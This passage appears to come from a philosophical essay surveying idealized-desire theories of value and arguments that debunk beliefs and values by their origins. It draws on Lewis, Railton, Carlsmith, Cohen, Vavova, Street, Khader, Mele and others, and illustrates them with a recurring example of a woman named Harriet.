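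Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of a 1989 paper, says that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it, and ideal conditions to be only the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Harriet wouldn't need to know everything, but she would have to imagine in full what it is like to live with her malice and without it, and see which desires she then wanted to have. Lewis also asks who "we" are, which matters if Harriet and her colleague would differ in what they value after imagining the same things.

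Michael Smith developed his version in response to a puzzle he presented in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium with Lewis and Johnston. Moral judgements seem to express beliefs, and anyone who makes one seems to have some motive to act on it. But motives consist of desires, and on Hume's view no belief guarantees a desire. Smith eventually proposed that to believe I have a reason to do something is to believe that I would want myself to do it if I were fully rational. Someone who believes this and still has no desire to do it is failing by her own standards.

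For Smith, a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has made her desires as coherent and unified as she can. He expected all fully rational agents to agree about what to do in any given circumstances, and accepted that if they wouldn't, no reasons of the kind he described exist.

These differences could change the verdict on Harriet. Her malice might pass Brandt's test, since it need not rest on any false belief, and still fail Smith's because it fits so badly with everything else she wants. Railton's adviser considers only what is good for her, apart from morality. Railton accepts that a knave may know his conduct is unjust and still have no reason to change it. So if her colleague's failure would make Harriet's life go better, the adviser might want her to keep quiet.

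### Why the ideal self gives advice

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, uses the example of an uneducated labourer to show why we can't simply say that a thing is good for someone if her fully informed self would want it for herself. The labourer's fully informed self has learned mathematics and knows the joy of proving theorems. That self may long for a difficult problem to work on, but this has little to do with what would make the labourer's life good.

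The simple version also fails when a person's reason to act depends on lacking information. Lonnie has a good reason to see a doctor, but Lonnie-Plus already knows what is wrong and doesn't need one. This mistake is an instance of the conditional fallacy, in which a philosopher defines something by what would be true under certain conditions and overlooks that those conditions would change the thing being defined. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that Railton designed his formula to avoid this. Lonnie-Plus doesn't want to see a doctor himself, but he can want Lonnie to see one. Similarly, a perfectly informed Harriet might feel no malice and enjoy working beside her colleague, yet want the actual Harriet to ask for a transfer.

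But Railton needs to say how the adviser decides what to want for someone else. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that shows only what suits John. Similarly, Shemmer says, if my informed self wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for me, we should conclude that he had a perverse wish to see me suffer. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because to be benevolent is to aim at another person's well-being, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

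Shemmer tries instead requiring that the advice be reasonable and that the adviser could justify it, at least in principle, to somebody the actual person has good reason to trust. Suppose my informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. He would like me to convert too, but he can't give me a reason to, so his wish doesn't count. Shemmer thinks this is the only coherent reading of Railton, and he argues that what it allows falls short of what we ordinarily mean by a person's good. This is a serious problem, because an account of a person's good should at least be recognisable as one.

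Connie Rosati asked in 1995 why a person should care what her adviser, an idealized version of herself, wants for her. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to empathise with the friends to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. If the woman lacks empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would want her to.

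Railton could reply that a person who wonders whether a desire is good for her is usually worried that she knows too little. If she learned that, with full information, she would want her actual self to drop the desire, she would normally worry more. He admits that this is a psychological fact, which neither reason nor logic need require. Rosati herself accepted that a fully informed standpoint could have authority for a person if it addressed the concerns that had led her to seek it. So the adviser's authority seems to depend on what the actual person already cares about. Harriet wants to know whether her malice would survive a clearer view of her colleague, but someone who prefers not to think about such questions might be unmoved.

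### Whether one mind could know all the options

Full information has to include what each option would be like, and it seems that often only experience can teach this. Sobel (1994) gave the example of first kisses. An adviser comparing all the first kisses someone might have would need to know what each is like as a first kiss, but once she has had a few, she can't experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone would.

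Rosati applied the same thought to whole lives. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because someone can try both without changing her tastes. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and one of "resolute obtuseness", in Norlin's phrase, is harder. Each life develops sensibilities that the other stifles, so only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either. An adviser who could appreciate both would need a character so changeable that she would have no standpoint of her own from which to prefer one.

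Letting the adviser live the lives one after another creates a further problem, because each life would affect how she experienced the next. The obtuse life may seem lonely to her after years of sympathy, but if she lives it first, other people's feelings may later seem like an intrusion. Her verdict may therefore depend on the order, even though she lives both lives either way, and the requirement of full information gives no reason to prefer either order.

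Perhaps she could forget each life before starting the next and then recover all the memories at once. The order of the lives would then make no difference, but we have no idea how someone would react to recovering so many memories, or why that reaction should determine how the labourer ought to live.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He suggests a weaker theory, on which the adviser knows everything the person is capable of knowing. A defender could also admit that the adviser can't rank every pair of lives. An account of well-being can leave some lives unranked and still imply that Lonnie shouldn't drink the milk, just as a definition of baldness doesn't have to classify every head.

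Even with these concessions, the theory can criticise many ordinary desires. It is less useful for decisions that would change what a person can appreciate. Harriet can imagine fairly well everything involved in her decision about the slides, but deciding whether to become someone who hardly notices her rivals is more like Rosati's choice between lives.

### Why improve the desires at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch objects that proponents of these theories have no good reason to improve anyone's desires. As Sobel explains, Enoch compares the agent with a watch. If I want to know the time, I should make sure the battery is charged, because a watch in good order is more likely to show the right time. But if whatever time my watch showed were right because the watch showed it, I would have no reason to check the battery. On these theories, Harriet's desires make things good for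 her, so it is similarly unclear why anyone should correct them before consulting them.

Enoch thinks this leaves the theories with a dilemma. If they rely on people's actual desires, they imply that it would be good for the woman to marry her sweetheart. They could get more plausible results by relying on improved desires, but those results can't be the only reason for using improved desires. Too many different theories could yield the same results, and choosing one for that reason alone would be ad hoc.

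Lewis had pointed out that people who are unsure whether something is good try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that they do so because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. He exempts theories that openly propose to revise our ordinary ideas about value, and Sobel notes that Lewis, Brandt and Railton had all offered theirs as proposals of that kind. Enoch's conclusion is therefore much weaker than it first appears.

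Sobel also answers directly, by comparing informed desire to a taste test. To find out which ice cream a person likes best, a tester might have her clear her palate between flavours and vary the order in which she tries them. He wants her to learn what each flavour is like, which is an ordinary fact, and he doesn't need to think that there is a correct favourite. Informing a desire similarly gives the agent an accurate forecast of what she would be getting. A desire that depends on a false picture isn't fully a desire for the thing as it really is, as with the woman who wants a marriage that exists only in her imagination.

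Enoch also argues that these theories should favour actual desires, because their aim was to connect a person's good with the person she actually is. Sobel replies that a visitor who asks local people where to eat doesn't feel alienated from the desires their answers will give her. Enoch continues the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey argues that subjectivism itself requires us to idealize people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think.

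Sobel's answer works well for the marriage, and it explains why Brandt wanted information and Lewis wanted imagination. It is less clear how it applies to intrinsic desires. The ice-cream taster presumably wanted a flavour she would enjoy all along, so she may only have learned from the test how to get it. And Harriet could forecast her colleague's humiliation perfectly and still want it as much as ever, while still wishing not to be malicious. Accurate forecasting also gives no reason to prefer a coherent set of desires to a conflicted one, or to ask her on a calm day instead of an angry one. Requiring coherence, as Smith does, or calm therefore needs a further justification.

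### Who chooses the procedure

Defenders of ideal selves also have to say which procedure is the right one, and Carlsmith finds problems with every answer he considers. Many processes would change what Harriet wants, including brainwashing and a blow to the head. We can't identify the right procedure by checking that it preserves her authoritative values, because on these theories those values are whatever the right procedure produces.

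He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and she has to decide whether her ideal self has read it. Perhaps the book is a kind of brainwashing, or perhaps it would show her a more compelling way to live. She already knows that if she read it, she would say it had opened her eyes, but knowing this doesn't help her decide between the two.

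Some methods of persuasion, such as a brilliant orator's, might work whatever their content, and we might distrust them for that reason. But the same reason would count against people's love of their home towns, since they would have loved another town if they had grown up there. It also may not apply to the novel, which may convert people because of its content.

The problem is worse if the procedure changes a person greatly, as full information probably would. Nobody with a human brain could know everything, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. It can't explain why, except to say that the result is a bit like happiness but, in short, not conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but his enhanced self warns him that this would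 be a ridiculous mistake. He would agree if he became that being, but he can't tell now whether it has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that doesn't rely on the agent's attitudes, because a fully informed agent would have no reason to put off a decision in case she learned something new. But Carlsmith points out that followers of Hume should never have expected full information to settle conflicts between intrinsic desires. If the facts a person already knows can't determine what she should want for its own sake, learning the rest won't help.

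The procedure therefore has to add something to information, such as empathy, calmness, or a particular way of balancing simple principles against judgements about cases. We can't work out from the facts which of these to add. We also can't adopt science's preference for simplicity, since these theories recognise no independent truth for simple values to match. Carlsmith also doubts that information gives the enhanced being any authority. Even if we expanded an ant into a vast mind, few people would consult that mind to find out what the ant really valued.

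The agent might instead use her present attitudes to choose the procedure. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a version of this proposal that appeals partly to what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. But Harriet may be as divided about procedures as she is about her colleague, trusting long solitary thought on some days and argument with friends on others. In that case, telling her to use the best procedure would not help, because she has not settled which one is best.

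Even if she clearly prefers one procedure, that preference is only one of her attitudes, and Carlsmith asks why it should have authority over the others, as Watson had asked about higher-order volitions. If her preference settles which procedure is right, she also can't be wrong about it. Suppose she favours a procedure and then learns that it would make her stop caring about her friends. She could reasonably count this against the procedure, but not if her preference has already settled the matter. Some people's favourite procedures would lock in their beliefs early and leave them permanently ignorant. To say that they should have chosen differently, we would have to appeal to what they would choose if they were better informed.

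We could let the agent's idealized attitudes determine how to idealize the agent's attitudes, but we would already need a way to idealize them, which raises the same question. We could instead accept any procedure that the resulting agent would approve of, but that test is too easy to pass. Brainwashing would pass it if it made people approve of having been brainwashed.

There is also no obvious place to stop adding checks. If what matters is what Carlsmith would want after ten copies of him thought for a thousand years, he can ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or a second group to check the first. In practice he would stop when more checking took too much time or effort, but that limit can't justify a stopping point in a theory of what *makes* things valuable. Mixing actual and idealized attitudes doesn't avoid the difficulty, because someone has to choose how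 to mix them.

### Convergence, vagueness and choice

Carlsmith considers the reply that almost any careful process might lead a given person to the same values, in whatever order she read the books, so the choice of procedure wouldn't matter. Smith's theory also needs different people to agree with each other. We have little evidence about such processes, and people can reach more than one reflective equilibrium even with ordinary abilities. Agreement also wouldn't prove much by itself, since all the enhanced versions of a person might agree only because they came across the same irresistible idea on the way to full information.

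A more modest reply is to tolerate some vagueness, as we do with the word "bald". Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that many of his possible improved selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats. So doing these things would be a mistake, even if those selves disagree about much else. This answers many practical worries. If nearly every better-informed and more thoughtful Harriet would be glad to lose her malice, she needn't decide which of them is the ideal one. But tolerating vagueness doesn't help the altruist with the novel, because some of her well-informed selves have read it and some haven't.

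Carlsmith thinks a person must partly choose her values and can't simply discover them. He illustrates this with a toy theory on which you should do whatever you would do if you had full information. Under this theory, an agent who already has full information should do whatever she would do in exactly her situation. But she is trying to do what she should, so she can go round in a circle forever unless she is willing to decide without looking for a further standard. Carlsmith thinks that people who rely on ideal selves have often hoped to avoid such decisions, and that their position is closer to existentialism than they realise.

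A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

This is liberating, but it brings back the difficulty with Frankfurt's appeal to decision. If Harriet decides to side with her malice, and there is no further standard for judging that decision, it is hard to see how she could have decided badly. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of such choices, but he thinks they needn't be like picking one of two identical tins from a shelf, since the person isn't indifferent between the options. That is a difference, but if Harriet's reasons for caring about one option are also attitudes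 she could reject, we still need to know why some choices would be better than others.

Carlsmith still uses ideal selves as advisers. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere, see other people's lives vividly, and take as long as it likes, but is no cleverer than he is. He trusts it partly because he can understand it. If the ghost made copies of itself, and the copies built a civilization and gradually altered their own minds, he would still wish them well but trust them less as they became harder to recognise. On this view, Harriet can take a small step that she already trusts, such as sleeping on the question or talking to someone who likes her colleague, and then decide on the next step once she is slightly better informed.

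Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, disputes one argument that it is always rational to defer to ideal reflection. According to this argument, a person who sticks to her present convictions may miss the answer if the procedures converge, and she loses nothing by deferring if they don't, because every outcome is then equally good. Gloor rejects the second claim. He says a person with settled convictions does have something to lose in that case, because she might give up what she thinks worth fighting for in exchange for a fairly arbitrary result. Someone who has hardly any convictions about a question has much less at stake.

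Gloor's point is a good objection to assuming that reflection carries no risk. It also suggests the compromise of reflecting in ways that fill gaps in one's values without endangering the firmest ones. A woman who is sure she wants to help others, but unsure what makes a life go well, could leave only the second question to her improved self. Carlsmith replied that people who are very unsure of their values might prefer cautious procedures too, since they may be unsure which changes would be improvements.

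But the size of the loss depends on a person's existing convictions, and strong convictions can be terrible. Jonathan Edwards firmly believed that the saved should feel no pity for the damned, and he would have counted it a loss if reflection had made him pity them.

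## Values that came from an arbitrary history

Edwards was the son of a Puritan minister in colonial Connecticut. If he had grown up among people who doubted that hell existed, he would probably never have held the view of the damned that he later defended carefully. Most people can say something similar about their own convictions, and many find it unsettling. G. A. Cohen's *Paradoxes of Conviction* argues from this influence of upbringing that a great many of our beliefs are irrational.

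Cohen grew up in the communist movement in working-class Montreal, and he remained a firm egalitarian. He imagines discovering an identical twin who grew up in a politically moderate home and learned to tolerate limited inequality. Cohen admits that meeting this twin would shake his confidence, even if the twin had no new arguments. He thinks an imaginary twin should trouble him just as much, since he knows such a person could easily have existed.

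### Oxford and Harvard

In 1961 Cohen could have studied philosophy at Oxford or Harvard. He chose Oxford because moving from Montreal to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to ask whether a claim was analytic or synthetic. An analytic sentence is true solely because of what its words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives the example "Pediatricians are doctors". "Pediatricians are rich" is synthetic, because its truth also depends on how much money pediatricians have.

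In his second year, Cohen read an article by Willard Van Orman Quine, a Harvard philosopher who denied that there were any analytic truths. Cohen didn't want Quine to be right, but he also didn't want to believe something just because he wanted it to be true. So he worked hard on Quine's arguments and concluded that they failed.

Most philosophers of Cohen's generation who had studied at Harvard rejected the distinction. He can't believe that this was a coincidence. He thinks students at each university found the local arguments especially persuasive because they heard them from people they knew. So in a sense he accepts the distinction because he went to Oxford, which is no reason to accept it.

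Cohen is interested in beliefs, including his own, that have survived the believer's reflection. In another of his examples, twins raised apart become a devout Presbyterian and a devout Catholic. Each has heard the other's arguments and knows how to answer them. Only their upbringing explains why they differ, though their evidence may explain everything they agree about.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

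1. If you know that you have no good reason to believe one thing rather than another, it isn't rational to believe it.
2. You have no good reason to prefer your belief to a rival one unless you can justifiably think that your grounds are better than those of people who hold the rival.
3. Many people who believe what they learned as children can see that their upbringing, and not any superiority in their grounds, explains why they hold that belief and not a rival.
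4. So those beliefs are irrational.

Cohen isn't sure that the argument is sound, but he finds it hard to say what is wrong with it. The argument doesn't undermine every belief we learn as children. Someone taught at school that the earth is round would have believed it was flat if his teachers had said so, but he can point to overwhelming evidence that it is round. The Presbyterian has no comparable evidence to offer her sister.

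She might say that she has studied Presbyterian theology in depth and that most Catholic criticisms of it are superficial. Cohen had often said the same about criticisms of Marxism. Studying one side in depth helps explain how intelligent people come to disagree, but it doesn't entitle either sister to her view, because each can be fairly sure that the other has studied an equally deep case for the opposite side.

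A critic might accept the conclusion and advise people to give up their religious and political beliefs, on the grounds that these are fanatical anyway. Cohen worries that life would then be dull, though he isn't sure this is a good objection. His better answer is that the problem also affects beliefs few people feel strongly about, such as whether "Pediatricians are doctors" is analytic.

Brian Barry objects to Cohen that two people can see the same play, agree about its good and bad points, and still disagree about how good it was. In Barry's view they aren't irrational, even though neither has conclusive reasons. Cohen replies that this depends on how they explain their disagreement. If each thinks he is the better judge of plays, they can comfortably go on disagreeing. But if both attribute the disagreement to their different backgrounds, Cohen finds it peculiar for them to persist.

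Whether it is peculiar depends on what they are disagreeing about. If there is a fact about how good the play was, at least one of them is wrong, and neither has any reason to think it is the other. But if each is only saying how much he enjoyed it, both can be right, and it doesn't matter that their backgrounds explain the difference.

### When a cause is evidence of error

The cause of a belief is sometimes also a reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes that Tom's baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. "Because I went to Oxford" gives a cause but not a reason. But a cause that isn't a reason for a belief need not be a reason against it. Boot, in a reply also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, argues that Cohen's argument is fallacious. The obvious suspicion is that Cohen's argument confuses the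 cause of a belief with the reason for it.

Cohen could answer that he has distinguished the two. He accepts that the Presbyterian has reasons, and asks why she thinks they are better than her sister's. Ronald Dworkin thought that someone in her position needn't be troubled by this. If she has good reasons, she can keep her belief and count herself lucky that her upbringing inclined her towards it.

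Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, thinks Dworkin's view has absurd results. Suppose I believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, and then learn that someone hypnotised me into believing it. The hypnosis has no bearing on what the capital of Maine is, but I should obviously be less confident. So learning what caused a belief can be a reason to doubt it. It is hard to say when, because if every such discovery counted, we would have to give up nearly all our beliefs. *Not So Irrelevant* adds that the religious, moral and political beliefs at the centre of people's lives may be the ones that social identity influences most.

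Schechter sets out the natural argument for always lowering one's confidence, that a belief with an irrelevant cause doesn't reflect the evidence alone. Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, thinks the right response depends on whether the cause made the believer likely to break her own standards of reasoning. He fills in Cohen's story in two ways.

Suppose first that Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards, but students at both are too ready to accept what the local experts say. Then Cohen has evidence that he reasoned in a way he himself thinks is bad. Elga compares him to a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement and often makes people feel more confident. She should trust her calculation much less, even if she made no mistake.

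Now suppose that the universities teach different standards, and that students at each apply theirs perfectly. Elga thinks that Cohen then has no special reason for doubt. Elga accepts that at least one university's standards must be wrong, so Cohen had at least an even chance of ending up with an unjustified view. But this should worry Cohen only if he needs an independent reason to think he was lucky enough to learn the right standards. If he needs that, Elga argues, he also needs an independent reason to think that he isn't in one of the many other states of mind that are perfectly coherent but unjustified. Nobody can give such a reason for all their beliefs at once. So, on Elga's view, the story only reminds Cohen of a sceptical problem that everyone already has.

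Vavova disagrees. In one of her examples, a participant in an experiment reads data about whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. She thinks the data overwhelmingly show that they do, so she buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email her that they had shown half the participants a video with hidden cues, and that everyone who saw the cues had interpreted the data as the cues suggested. They won't tell her which group she was in.

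She can't reasonably reply, "Pets do help, and I believe that they help, so luckily I didn't see the cues." To put invented numbers on the case, suppose that people who saw no cues read such data correctly nine times out of ten, and people who saw them read it correctly half the time. Before she looks at the data again, she should put her own chance of having read it correctly at

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

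The experimenter also knows that somebody might once have shown him hidden cues, but he has no evidence that anyone did, so he can carry on as before. Vavova concludes that we should distinguish the mere possibility of error, which is always there, from evidence that makes error probable. Her rule is that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments for it.

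Cohen's actual case seems to meet this condition. He thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, and studying at Oxford didn't change his mind. If there is a fact about the analytic-synthetic distinction, most students at one of the two universities were led to the wrong view. Leaving aside his own view of the distinction, he has no more reason to think it was Harvard than Oxford. He would have more reason if he had learned, say, that Quine was a spellbinding teacher and his Oxford counterparts were bores. He could then reasonably suspect that charm had done more to persuade students at Harvard.

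This also seems to be the right verdict when the universities teach different standards. A warning that half of all students acquire bad standards is much more specific than the thought that anyone's standards might be bad. But Elga has another argument, about an imagined woman named Jill. When she was a baby, her parents tossed a coin and gave her a treatment that makes arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive. Her twin brother got the opposite treatment. If nobody could reasonably stand by a judgement while believing that a coin had determined how she would judge, then Jill could never reasonably believe her parents' confession, however good the evidence for it. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that people may sometimes say they got lucky in their considered judgements.

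The argument works because Elga stipulates that the treatment affects everything Jill concludes about God, including what she concludes after taking the treatment into account. Most upbringings aren't so thorough. The Presbyterian and her sister could both notice their situation and become less sure for the same reason. If they did, their new uncertainty would not depend on which of them grew up where. So Elga's argument shows that people must stand by some of their judgements whatever caused them, but not that the Presbyterian may stand by hers.

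White suspects that the problem is really about disagreement. On his view, Cohen should be bothered because equally able people think he is wrong, and it doesn't matter how he came to his own view. White considers a version of the story where Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen knows that if it had any, they would reject the distinction. White agrees that Cohen should still worry, and he thinks the best explanations of why also depend on disagreement.

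Vavova replies that people can have reason to doubt a belief that everyone shares. If a dictator has brainwashed an entire population, its members shouldn't be reassured that nobody disagrees. And two people splitting a bill may get different totals just because one of them added wrongly, even if nothing in their past is suspicious. She therefore treats disagreement and suspicious causes as two sorts of evidence that one has made a mistake, which seems right. The Catholic twin matters to her sister mostly because she shows what the same mind would have concluded somewhere else.

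Many real cases are less clear than these. Harriet's father taught her that helping a rival is soft, and she may have no idea how reliable he was about this. Yarandi (2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning that a belief has an irrelevant cause makes someone uneasy but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that the person then has a reason to address the unease, for example by looking into the matter. Harriet could ask people from other kinds of families what happened when they helped their rivals.

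### When every value is in question

Vavova's rule requires people to set aside a doubtful belief and judge their reliability by the rest of what they think, which is possible only if some beliefs are left. She imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have nothing to judge with, so he couldn't have an independent reason to think he was mistaken.

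A stricter rule would require people to revise a belief unless they have an independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. This Cohen would then have to give up everything. So would anyone who wondered whether her eyes were reliable, because every way of checking them relies on her senses. Vavova rejects the stricter rule for this reason.

Cohen's second premise is close to the stricter rule, since it requires people to give up a belief unless they can justify thinking their grounds are better. If Vavova is right, the premise is too strong in general. She and Cohen agree about the two universities only because he has positive reason to think them equally good.

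The difference between the rules matters most when someone challenges all our values at once. Charles Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* that if human beings lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Natural selection gave us different feelings about our families because our ancestors reproduced differently. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) uses such evolutionary explanations to argue against realism, the view that some things are valuable whether or not anyone values them. Street asks realists whether the forces that shaped our values are related to these independent truths about value, and she thinks neither answer is acceptable.

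If realists say there is no relation, they must accept that evolution pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. Our values could still be roughly correct, but only by an extraordinary coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine where the boat goes.

Realists might say instead that natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp truths about value. Street thinks this is bad science. Parents who felt that they ought to look after their children left more surviving descendants than parents who didn't. This would have happened even if parents had no such duty, so the explanation doesn't need the judgement to be true. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the realist answer and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed, but anyone who accepts it still has to say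 what the truth of these judgements adds to the simpler explanation.

Street concludes that realists can't accommodate what we know about evolution. She rejects realism and holds that what is valuable depends on our attitudes. Strictly, though, her argument allows realists to keep their view if they admit that they have no idea what is valuable.

The most promising realist reply, which David Enoch and others have developed, accepts that selection never favoured a grasp of truths about value. It assumes that survival is usually at least somewhat good. Natural selection gave us attitudes that helped our ancestors survive and raise children, so we tend to value survival and the things that promote it. If those things are good, our values are roughly correct, and this isn't a coincidence, because selection led us to value them by favouring attitudes that promote survival. Once people have some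 roughly correct values, they can reason from them to correct their other values.

Street's supporters object that this assumes what is in dispute, since a realist isn't entitled to say that survival is good when the question is whether evolution has misled us about what is good. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* suggests an answer. The debunker claims that we have no reason to think that the forces that shaped our evaluative attitudes would lead us to the truth. But if we set aside every belief about what is valuable, we also have no reason to think that they would lead us away from it, just as we can't say that drifting with the tide will probably miss Bermuda without knowing something about where Bermuda is.

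Street could reply that few of the possible systems of value would be correct, so ours probably isn't. That would be a strong argument if we could treat all the possibilities as equally likely. But realists think they have reasons to rule most of them out. For example, they think killing one's brothers is obviously not a duty. It isn't clear why they should ignore such reasons unless they must ignore all their reasons. *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, which responds to Street's critics, acknowledges that the most compelling criticisms of her argument suggest that it has unacceptable implications, such as scepticism about everything.

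Values still differ from eyesight. Biologists explain why eyes evolved by mentioning the predators and cliff edges that eyes help animals to see, but they can explain parental love without mentioning whether it is right. Realists therefore have to accept that they can explain why their values match the truth only by relying on some of those values. This is a weakness of their theory and may be a good reason to prefer one without it. But it doesn't give a realist a reason to think she was wrong to value her children.

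The reply doesn't show that our values are right either. Darwin's bee-people could say that killing brothers is good, that evolution led them to value it, and that they are lucky to have such reliable feelings. Their morality and ours each meet their own standards, as Hume's moral sense does.

Evolutionary explanations are more useful when they target only some of our values. *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, a later paper by Vavova, argues that the debunker faces a dilemma, because either we have no reason to worry about our moral beliefs or we have one and can use it to correct ourselves. For example, if evolution explains Giovanni's strong reaction to a child he can see, he can use his other judgements about what people owe each other to decide whether distance matters. He couldn't do this if he had set aside all such judgements.

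### What could be wrong with a desire's origin

Cohen remarks that people accept fairly easily that the past shaped their feelings, but less easily that it shaped their beliefs. A woman who loves the sea because she grew up beside it hasn't got anything wrong. An intrinsic desire can't be false, so learning its cause can't show that it is probably false. Values are less straightforward because they involve judgements. If those judgements can be mistaken, Vavova's rule applies to them. If they can't, anyone who thinks a value has a bad origin must explain in some other way why that origin is bad.

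People may sometimes want too little because they have come to expect too little. The political theorist Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has changed a belief, and could find out that it was false by tasting a grape. Elster is more interested in someone who stops wanting what she can't have. He calls the result an adaptive preference, and thinks that the discomfort of wanting something out of reach produces it without the person noticing.

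Other adjustments to circumstances are deliberate. A violinist who loses a finger may set about learning to love conducting, knowing what she is doing and why. People also change their preferences because they learn something, as a fox might stop wanting grapes after finding that they make him ill. Elster suggests seeing what happens when the grapes come within reach. If the fox wants them again, he had probably only adapted, whereas a fox who had learned that grapes made him ill would leave them alone.

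Elster argued against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If people stop wanting what they can't get, a government could do well by this measure without giving anyone more to eat.

But it isn't obvious that the fox has gone wrong. He can't get the grapes, and he is happier for not wanting them. Most of us have adapted in the same way to not being Olympic sprinters, and would gain nothing by wishing we were. The trouble seems to lie in what others, or the fox himself, might infer from his contentment. If someone doesn't want a thing, that is usually some evidence that she would get little from it. But if she doesn't want it because she could never have it, her indifference isn't evidence of how much she would get from it. So even if the fox is right not to pine for the grapes, his indifference isn't a good reason to leave them out of reach.

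Other people can easily misuse this point. Suppose an aid worker meets a woman who eats last and gives the best food to her sons. He may conclude that poverty and sexism have distorted her preferences, and that he needn't take them seriously. Serene Khader warns against this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). The woman may have no doubt that she deserves as much food as anyone else, and may also know that only her sons will support her when she is old. Her choice would then be a sensible trade-off between bad options, and those options are what should change.

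Khader also rejects the idea that people with adaptive preferences are generally unable to govern their own lives. Roughly, she says a preference should concern us when it is at odds with a person's basic flourishing, developed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if the person could examine it under better conditions. Even then, Khader wants outsiders to deliberate with the person, because they may have misunderstood what the person wants and why.

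So the origin of a preference isn't enough to condemn it. Plenty of good preferences developed in terrible conditions, such as a former prisoner's hatred of cruelty to prisoners. To pick out the preferences that should worry us, Khader has to rely on a view about what is good for people, and that view has a history too. But her advice works even for someone who is unsure about that view, because we can often make the other option available and then see what the woman wants.

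### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes someone who, unlike the violinist, took no part in changing what she wanted. Ann and Beth teach philosophy at the same university. Ann is devoted to her work and publishes a great deal, while Beth has other interests and publishes less. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive, so he hires psychologists to study Ann, and they conclude that she is so productive because of how she ranks her values. He then has brainwashers secretly give Beth the same ranking and remove all her competing values. Beth wakes up loving her work, and when she reflects on her values, she endorses them as fully as Ann endorses hers.

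Ann and Beth are now psychological twins with respect to these values. If autonomy depends only on how a person's current attitudes fit together, then either both women are autonomous with respect to the values or neither is. Mele thinks Ann is and Beth is not. Ann formed her values over many years by using her own capacities to judge and revise them. The brainwashers bypassed those capacities in Beth, and she can't now get rid of the values they gave her.

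Frankfurt, who explained identification by the structure of a person's attitudes, accepted the consequence that Mele rejects. He thought that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character and she identifies with it, she is responsible for what she then does. He argued that circumstances we don't control shape all of us. This is a serious challenge to Mele, because although Ann may have formed her values for herself, she used earlier values to do it, and she got the earliest of those from her parents without being asked.

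Beth's case disturbs us partly because the dean wronged her. He used her to raise the department's output, and she lost things she cared about. This can be true even if her new values are completely her own. Suppose instead that a rare fever had changed her values in the same way. Nobody has wronged her, but something still seems amiss, because she stopped caring about her garden and her friends without ever finding anything wrong with them.

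This also distinguishes Beth from a small child whose parents teach her to be kind. The parents don't usually wipe out existing commitments, and they leave the child able to question the lesson later. If she can't question it, she is more like Beth, and it seems right to be more suspicious of her values.

### Asking the person who changed

John Christman tried to explain what is wrong in Beth's case without requiring people to have chosen all of their values. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she attended to how it developed and did not resist that development, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from something that inhibits reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

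The test works well in ordinary cases. If Harriet's malice came from her teacher comparing her with a cleverer girl, it fails the test, because she would have resisted that influence had she noticed it. Her love of chess may have begun because her grandfather played with her every Sunday. She didn't choose that desire either, but it passes because she would not have objected to how it began.

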